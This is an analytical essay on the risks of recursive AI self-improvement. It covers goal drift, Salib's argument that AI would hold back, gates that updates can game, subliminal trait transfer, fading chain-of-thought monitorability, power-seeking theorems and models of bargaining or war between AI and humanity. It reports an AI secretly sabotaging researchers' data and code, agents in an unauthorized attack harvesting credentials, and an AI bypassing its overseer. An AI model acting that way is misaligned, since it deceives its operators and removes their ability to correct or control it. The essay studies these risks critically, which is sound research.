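The agent has proved that the bridge will hold without knowing anything about the bridge. If it also accepted the rule for the statement that the bridge will collapse, it could prove that statement in the same way. An agent that trusted its proofs on every subject could therefore prove anything, including contradictions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot show that its proofs of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove the statement.

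### Ways around Löb's theorem

An agent could avoid this problem by giving its successor a weaker proof system, which the agent can prove reliable using its own stronger one. But if every generation does this, the systems keep getting weaker. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next, and none falls below a chosen level of reasoning power. It also suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief lead to contradictions when agents reason about themselves, then changes the rules of logic in response.

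An agent that trusts its future self without reason avoids the contradictions but can behave foolishly. Suppose its only task is to press a button once, on any day. Each day it trusts that it will press the button tomorrow, so it never presses it. *Embedded Agency* calls this the procrastination paradox.

Löb's theorem also doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches first results for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value. The paper assumes that an agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. If so, for every plan in which the agent modifies itself, another plan produces the same behaviour without the modification. The two plans are equally good, so the agent never has a reason to prefer modifying itself.

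But this agent chooses its whole plan in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a decision it couldn't predict. An agent that decides one step at a time can work against itself. Suppose it must choose twice between a red and a green button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red now and end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to change how it makes decisions. Demski and colleagues can rule out these cases by assumption, but they admit that this more or less assumes the trust they wanted to explain.

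Today's language models act without waiting for a proof, so Löb's theorem won't stop them from helping to build successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which is roughly what human developers rely on when they test a new model. An AI system that cared about its goals would then have the same problem as its developers, which is that tests can miss things.

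### Salib's argument that AI would hold back

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that this problem might stop an AI system from improving itself at all. He reasons that if more capable AI is dangerous to humans because its goals may differ from theirs, it is dangerous to less capable AI for the same reason.

In his main example, developers reward an AI for making paperclips. It makes them by bending metal, and comes to value the bending itself. It then trains a successor with the same reward. The successor finds that casting metal is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but from the first AI's point of view it wastes metal that could have been bent. Using the same reward didn't give the successor the same goal, and the first AI can't copy its goal directly unless it can find that goal among billions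 of numbers in its own network.

Exact copies avoid this problem, but their goals may still conflict. If the AI's goal is to maximize the metal that *it* bends, each copy will try to get the metal for itself. Salib thinks goals of this kind are likely, because developers usually reward a system for what it does itself. He considers faster hardware a safer kind of improvement, though even that might change the system's priorities.

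Salib predicts that AI systems would understand the danger of improving themselves before they could prevent it. Most people can understand the argument that powerful AI might turn on its makers, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI systems acquire these abilities in the same order, they will at some point be able to improve themselves but know that it isn't safe. He therefore expects progress to level off at roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". If alignment is easier than he thinks, AI systems could safely improve themselves sooner, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too.

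People still direct AI research, and a system's reluctance makes no difference if its developers can train the next one anyway. Progress did not level off in 2026, but this hardly tests Salib's prediction, because developers were not waiting for the models' consent. Salib recognizes that developers might press on regardless, and suggests that AI systems could respond by secretly corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. An AI that did this would slow a dangerous technology, but it would also be deceiving its operators.

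Competition could have the same effect among AI systems as among companies. An AI that refused to build a successor might lose out to one that agreed. Salib replies that AI systems may cooperate better than people, because they could show each other their code or predict what exact copies of themselves would do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of them copies of one model, coordinated on a large scale. But copies of one company's model can cooperate much more easily than rival companies' models can.

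An AI might also have no preference about its successor's goals. A system whose only goal is to finish its current task has no reason to preserve that goal in later models. If some systems resist building successors, developers will probably use those that don't, and these may take the least care to pass on their goals.

Even a system that does care might take the risk. Suppose it could bend 1 tonne of metal, while a successor with the same goal would bend 100 tonnes and a successor with a different goal would bend none. If it had to decide immediately and wanted to bend the most metal on average, it would build the successor whenever the chance of a shared goal was above 1%. Above that threshold, it would hold back only if it expected to improve the odds by waiting or disliked risk. Salib has shown that an AI could have a good reason not to improve itself, but this is too uncertain to rely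 on as a safeguard.

### Small losses over many generations

Suppose AI systems build their successors, and each generation keeps 99% of the dispositions that matter for safety, such as asking before doing something nobody authorized. After *n* generations, 0.99^*n* of those dispositions remain, which is about 60% after 50 generations. If each generation keeps 99.9%, about 95% remain after 50.

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that losses add up and that nothing corrects them. Losses would not add up if developers trained every generation afresh on the same human writing and written principles. They would add up if each generation learned from the last, like a photocopy of a photocopy, which is closer to what happens when AI systems produce the training data and judge the results. Losses could also speed up, because a system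 that no longer tended to report its own faults would be less likely to report the next loss.

Even poor checks can make a large difference. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of the previous generation's goals, and every ten generations people check the system and restore half of whatever is missing. The share of the original goals that remains would never fall below about 82%, because later checks may catch faults that earlier ones missed. But if half of the faults were of a kind that the checks could never detect, only about 78% would remain after 50 generations and about 37% after 200, even if people repaired everything else perfectly.

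Goal preservation could make such losses permanent. In a shorter version of his paper for the Alignment Forum, Salib points out that a successor whose values had changed would not want to change back. It would protect its new goals for the same reason its predecessor protected the old ones. A system that preserves its goals well therefore helps people only if those goals are right when it starts preserving them.

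Faster self-improvement puts more generations between human checks. Suppose each generation kept 99% of the previous one's goals and humans checked once a year. By the next check, 98% would remain if a new generation came every six months, 89% if one came every month, and 59% if one came every week. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most about six generations a year, so 50 generations would take more than eight years. But the extra time would help only if people used it to run checks that could find what had gone wrong.

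AI systems could also do the checking, so checks could keep up with any pace of development. Anthropic's automated researchers have already mitigated some known failures. But checkers from the same line of models as the systems they check might lose the same dispositions.

### Passing every test while getting worse

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show how a system can get worse while passing an automatic test at every step. Suppose the test has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version of the system solves all ten correctly but too slowly, so it scores zero. Each new version solves one more task within the time limit but gets another task wrong:

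| Version | Right and fast | Right but slow | Wrong | Test score | Tasks it can really do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Third | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Fourth | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Fifth | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Sixth | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test score rises with each update, so an automatic gate that accepts any update with a higher score would accept all five, even though the system loses half of its real ability. Nobody in this example is trying to cheat. The gate can't detect the loss because the test doesn't count slow correct answers. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They don't know how quickly a system could get worse if it adapted to the schedule of the checks.

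They also prove that without a time limit, no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. An update could run the gate on itself, then work badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. Making the gate's decisions random doesn't solve this, and hiding its code only makes such an update harder to write. Requiring a proof that each update is better would keep out bad updates, but it would also reject infinitely many good ones.

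This is a worst-case result, and Moser and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out self-improvement or useful gates. A real AI system is unlikely to contain a copy of the gate, but it may learn to predict what the gate rewards, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to do. Time limits block the self-referring update, because running the gate inside it takes too long, but they don't prevent the gradual decline shown in the table. The theorem doesn't apply to gates that consult people, though people can be fooled in other ways.

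### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A disposition can also pass from one model to another through training data in which a reader would not notice it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues from 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. Then they trained "student" models on those numbers. Some of the students named the cat as their favourite animal and wrote things like "Purrfect!"

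Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it with a small open Qwen model. Another group found it with a Gemma model. The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that changes a model through a small add-on, like the rank-1 adapters in emergent misalignment research. If that is right, other training methods might not pass on traits this way.

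A fondness for cats is harmless, but developers who train new models on the output of old ones can't assume they would notice a worse trait by reading the data. The effect could in principle pass on good dispositions too, but it doesn't ensure that they survive. The student picked up the fondness for cats only some of the time.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can also look for changed goals in a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If training doesn't reward or penalize this reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on this kind of record.

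In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading companies and institutes warned early that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning might not last, calling it a "new and fragile opportunity". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and answers. OpenAI has also said its models' reasoning is generally easy to monitor, but warned that this could change.

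In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this check was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, so it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at controlling how they reason and can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki gives no figures, and he is describing one company's models. But he calls the method OpenAI's primary bet for checking whether alignment carries over to new situations, so he had reason to want it to work.

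He hopes that developers can make reasoning easier to monitor again, or combine it with monitors that directly access a model's internal activity. He also expects the need for confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of AI progress. That would leave more time between generations if companies wait until they have that confidence.

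## Whether different goals would lead to conflict

Step 4 of the argument holds that an AI system would come into conflict with us if it ended up with goals that nobody intended and kept them through every redesign. That depends on whether its goals would make it compete with us for the same things, and on whether the two sides could reach a deal.

### Conflict, indifference and war

Two parties are in *conflict* when each side's gain is a loss for the other. In a dry summer, a mill and a farm on the same small river are in conflict, because each loses whatever water the other takes. Wanting different things, as the neighbours with their roses and clocks do, is not enough to put two parties in conflict.

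Now suppose a factory upstream kills the river's fish by discharging hot water. Its owners gain nothing from the dead fish. This is *harm through indifference*. It is just as bad for the fish, but the owners might have cooled the discharge if they had cared even slightly about the river, whereas the miller and the farmer would both still need the water even if they were close friends.

*War* is an attempt to settle a conflict by force. The miller and the farmer could instead go to court, or agree to use the water on alternate days. Most conflicts never become wars, so an AI system whose goals competed with ours would not necessarily fight us.

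### Different goals, the same means

The usual reason to expect competition is instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists survival, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as means that would help with a wide range of final goals. The full argument from there to conflict has five steps:

1. An AI system has a final goal and plans how to achieve it.
2. Whatever the goal is, the system could probably achieve more of it by staying switched on and having more resources.
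3. The system therefore tries to stay on and to get more resources.
4. People control the switch and own the resources.
5. The system therefore tries to take things that people want to keep.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) retells an extreme example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine that has to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computers.

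The move from the second step to the third is weaker than it looks, because whether a means is worth pursuing depends on what the agent would have to give up and how much it values that. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first.

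Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, described the evidence from real systems as limited, but in 2026 many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected login details or explored systems in case they found something useful. Fourie argues that tendencies like these can follow from giving a system any long-term end, and that developers should expect to manage rather than eliminate them.

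### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the third step mathematically. They model the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has a finite number of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. An *optimal policy* is a way of choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible over time.

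Suppose an agent can choose "off", which leads to a single final state, or "on", which lets it choose among three final states, A, B and C. It stays in its final state forever, and its only goal is to maximize its long-run average reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. The highest reward lands on "off" in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18, so staying on is optimal three-quarters of the time, even though the agent was not given a desire to survive.

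The theorem covers much more complicated cases. Suppose that, once you relabel the states, the possible futures after one action include all the possible futures after another. Then, under some further conditions on how the agent can reach those futures, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the action with more options as favour the other. In this sense, Turner and colleagues write that optimal policies "tend to" keep options open. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the usual score.

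They define the *power* of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions. If each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that is off can expect a reward of ½, while one that is on can pick the best of three final states and expect ¾. But more power isn't always better for a particular goal. In one of their small examples, the action that leads to more power is the right choice for only a third of random reward functions.

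Turner and colleagues' results apply to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. In real tasks, agents usually observe only part of the world, and trained systems are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. But they say they have not proved that a superintelligence would seek power. They also had no formal account of when an agent that seeks power takes it from others, so the fifth step remains a conjecture.

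In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad, who also criticized the singularity hypothesis, objects to the counting. He imagines replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states such as counting sheep. If Dreamland had ten final states in the example above, there would be 13 in all, and the highest reward would be in Dreamland 77% of the time. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to dream. If that seems silly because a sensible agent would value all the dreams about equally, then counting rearrangements is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

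The objection defeats the counting argument, but the basic idea partly survives. Many more goals depend on whether the world is full of forests or paperclips than on the difference between one dream and another. An agent whose goal depends on the state of the world usually has more influence over the result if it stays on. That was plausible before anyone proved a theorem, and it still doesn't show how much the agent would sacrifice to stay on.

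### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. He assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out. The values are independent, have the same average, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. He assumes that Sia chooses rationally and asks whether she would be more likely to choose some acts than others.

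With only two acts, she would not. If Sia has to choose between calculating more digits of π and taking a break to seize humanity's resources, the odds are even. When there are three or more acts, Gallow finds three biases:

- She is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance.
- She is more likely to preserve her current desires.
- She is more likely to choose acts that give her more choices later.

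The bias against chance is fairly small. Suppose Sia can have one certain outcome or take either of two gambles, each with even odds between two other outcomes. If the random values follow a bell curve, she chooses the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each gamble about 32%. A gamble's value is the average of two random numbers, so it tends to be less extreme and is less often the highest.

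Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Becoming more intelligent might even leave more to chance, since Sia can't tell what she would choose afterwards. The biases can also work against each other. An early act that keeps more choices open is part of more possible plans, but its results are harder to predict, and Gallow says he has no idea which effect would usually be stronger. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the bias towards preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

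This is a good argument against calling catastrophe the default outcome, but it isn't very reassuring. Gallow also proves that Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any particular act out of *n*. If one of four acts would disempower humanity, she has at least a 1 in 8 chance of choosing it.

It is also odd to assume that the values are independent, because then knowing that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips would tell us nothing about how she feels about a world with a million and one. Any goal we would recognize gives similar values to similar worlds. An agent that wants more of almost anything physical could also use more material and energy. Gallow challenges people who object to his way of choosing desires at random to propose a better one. There is no agreed alternative, but developers don't choose an AI's goals at random, so it matters more which goals training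 produces and how strongly a system pursues them.

### How far a system would go

Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often treat as one: that power may be useful to an AI, that the AI may pursue power, and that it may pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses control. Most people find money useful and try to earn some, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without destroying its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

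An AI can be misaligned without being dangerous. Thorstad's example is a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea. The danger comes from a system that gives far too little weight to people's loss of control, or values something else so highly that enough of it would outweigh that loss.

Suppose a system counts the overthrow of humanity as a loss of 1,000. If the most it could gain from its task is 100, it would never overthrow us to complete it. But if every extra paperclip is worth 1 and it could make a billion by taking over, the gain would far outweigh the loss. A goal that the system can complete is therefore much safer than one with no upper limit, even if the system cares equally about people in both cases.

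Thorstad thinks that capable systems are unlikely to go so badly wrong. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because an answer to an obvious moral question doesn't show what a system would do under pressure during a long task. Most of the active agents in the Hugging Face incident joined an attack they knew was unauthorized. But Thorstad is right that this was a long way from trying to take control of humanity, and that anyone who predicts such an attempt needs to argue for it.

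### Bargaining instead of fighting

Even two sides with opposed goals usually have a reason not to fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarizes political scientist James Fearon's 1995 argument that war wastes enough for both sides to do better by dividing whatever they are fighting over according to their strength. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this reasoning to AI systems roughly as powerful as humanity. He excludes much stronger systems because they would not bargain with humans, just as people don't bargain with ants.

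Suppose an AI and humanity both want the same prize, worth 1 in total. The AI would win a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would cost it 0.1 and humans 0.15. The expected results are:

- AI: 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6
- Humans: 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15

The AI does better by accepting any share above 0.6 than by fighting, and humans do better by accepting any share above 0.15, which leaves the AI less than 0.85. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.85 is therefore better for both than war. The width of that range, 0.25, equals the amount the two sides would waste by fighting.

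The range can disappear if the AI and humans disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 90% chance and humans think it has 50%. The AI expects 0.8 from fighting, so it won't accept less. Humans expect 0.35, so they won't offer the AI more than 0.65. In general, no deal is possible when the gap between the two estimates exceeds their combined losses from fighting. Here the gap is 0.4 and the combined losses are only 0.25.

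Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. There has never been a war between them to learn from. Scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to who would win one, and nobody knows how well biological, chemical or other weapons designed for use against people would work against machines. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently. Each has a reason to bluff, and bluffing works better when the truth is hard to check. A difference in understanding could therefore turn a conflict into a war even if it played no part in causing the conflict.

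Once fighting starts, the two sides may also struggle to limit it. Human enemies have often kept wars smaller by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory, so the two sides might have no matching restraint to offer each other. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore expects to do better by limiting the war only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

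### When one side is getting stronger

Now suppose both sides agree about the odds, but the AI is improving and will soon have a 99% chance of winning. Its expected payoff from a war would then be 0.89, while humans could expect to lose more than they gained. The AI could demand the whole prize, and humans would do better to hand it over than to fight. If humans foresee this, they may prefer to fight now, for an expected payoff of 0.15.

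War leaves both sides worse off than a binding deal would. If the AI could bind itself to leave humans 0.3 forever, it would keep 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, and humans would get twice as much as they expect from fighting. But the AI would have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer feared a war. The deal can therefore fail even if neither side is cruel or mistaken. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, to stop the balance of power from changing.

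The speed of the change matters because a rising power can make concessions before it takes over. Suppose the prize yields the same amount every year for 20 years. Fighting now would give humans 15% of the total on average, or three years' worth. If the AI will become dominant within a year, the most it can give them before then is one year's worth, so they fight.

If their prospects in a war fell more slowly, from 0.15 now to 0.12 next year and by 0.03 each year after that, they could take the whole prize for a year and still have the option of fighting. Fighting then would give them 0.12 of the remaining 19 years, or 2.28 years' worth. Waiting is therefore worth 3.28 years in total, compared with 3 for fighting now. Waiting remains better in each of the following years, and the AI also gets more than it would by fighting. According to Goldstein, Fearon similarly concluded in 1996 that rational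 parties may be able to avoid war when power shifts continuously.

Recursive self-improvement is dangerous in this model even if it gives the AI no new goals, because it could produce the kind of sudden change that makes a deal impossible. Goldstein recommends limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow, which would make such a change less likely, and also recommends measuring those capabilities better and designing AI systems to analyse evidence more as people do.

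Some deals between humans and an AI change the balance of power. An AI that agrees to an off switch gives humans power over every later disagreement, while humans who agree to let an AI improve itself give it power over them. Compromise is difficult because even a limited right to self-improvement makes the AI stronger in the next round of bargaining.

### Legal rights and trade

Salib and Goldstein proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. At present, the owners of an AI system can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like, and nobody has to keep a promise to it. So an AI with goals of its own would have little to lose by attacking humans. If it could earn and keep property, it would risk losing that property in a war.

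In their simplest model, one AI and one united humanity each decide once whether to attack or ignore the other. Suppose each side gets 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

If peace also allows trade worth another 4 to each side over the years, it is worth 7, and a side gains more by keeping peace with a peaceful partner than by attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than one-third likely to keep it. Trade therefore makes peace possible in this example but does not guarantee it. Rights that both sides trust would help by giving each a reason to expect peace from the other.

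The proposal depends on people having something to sell. The economic principle of comparative advantage implies that they might, even if AI is better at everything. Suppose an AI can produce 100 reports or 100 drawings in an hour, while a person can produce one report or four drawings. The AI gives up one report for each drawing it makes, while the person gives up only a quarter of a report. If the AI writes reports and trades half a report for each of the person's drawings, both gain. The person now gets two reports for an hour's work instead of one.

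But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If the AI can run another copy of itself for a dollar an hour, 100 drawings cost it a dollar, so it won't pay anyone more than a cent for one. The person could earn at most four cents an hour. Whether that buys enough to eat depends on the price of food, which could rise if AI systems wanted the same land and energy. Horses could still pull carts after people had cars and tractors, but their work was no longer worth the price of their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

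Unlike horses, people can own property, so those with land or shares might live well without selling their labor. The proposal would then depend less on which legal rights AI systems have than on whether they respect people's legal rights. While the two sides are roughly equal in power, each can punish the other for breaking the rules, but a much stronger AI could choose to keep the courts or ignore them.

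Under the bargaining model, the human position could become weak. Humans can demand at most their own chance of winning plus what the AI would lose by going to war. If the AI has a 0.99 chance of winning and war would lose it 0.1 of the prize, humans can demand up to 0.11 of the prize. If the AI found a way to reduce that loss to 0.001, they could demand only 0.011. Trade adds to this only as long as people can do something for the AI that is worth more to it than the space and materials they use. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is therefore most convincing for the period, possibly short, when AI systems can do serious damage but still need humans.

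### Going elsewhere

Some people hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth. Space contains far more energy and material, and machines don't need air or mild weather, so a superintelligence might have no reason to compete with us for the planet.

MIRI nevertheless considers it lethally dangerous to build a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Yudkowsky's best-known argument is that an AI needn't hate people to destroy them, because they consist of atoms that it could use for something else. By this reasoning, an AI that wants as much as possible of anything would want Earth as well as the rest of the solar system, and it would start on Earth because the nearest metal, factories and power stations are there. And if it left people alone, they might build a rival.

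How much an AI would give up by sparing us still matters. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us ours. If it cared about people even a little, that might be enough for it to spare us, as it would have been for the factory and the fish. If it didn't care at all, even a tiny gain would be a reason to take the light, unless people could make it lose more by doing so.

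### Conflict between parties that want the same thing

Better goals would not prevent every conflict. Suppose an AI system and a team of engineers run a dam together, and both want as few people as possible to die. After heavy rain, the AI estimates a 60% chance that the dam will burst, which would kill 1,000 people, while the engineers estimate only a 1% chance. Opening the gates would prevent a burst but flood a village, and both sides expect the flood to kill 50 people. The AI opens the gates because it expects 600 deaths from waiting. The engineers expect only 10, so they close the gates again.

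Each side believes the other is setting back its goal, although neither would gain from the other's loss if they agreed on the facts. This kind of conflict is easier to end than one over land or water, because both sides want to know the truth and have good reason to share their evidence. But they may not have time to share it before the dam bursts. And if the AI's evidence is a pattern that no engineer can understand, the engineers have to decide how much to trust it.

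An overseer in that position may reasonably veto good decisions. Suppose 95% of an AI's proposals are good and worth 1 each, while 5% are disastrous and worth −100 each. If the overseer can't tell them apart, approving a proposal is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on average, so she should reject them all, including the 95% she would have wanted if she had understood them.

An AI that knew its proposal was good might be tempted to bypass the person who approves proposals, but she can't make an exception for confidence because a mistaken AI could be just as confident. If the bad proposals came from errors, changing the AI's goals wouldn't solve this, but a better way of checking proposals would. If 99.5% of the proposals that passed the check were good, approving one would be worth about 0.5 on average, and she could say yes without following the AI's reasoning.
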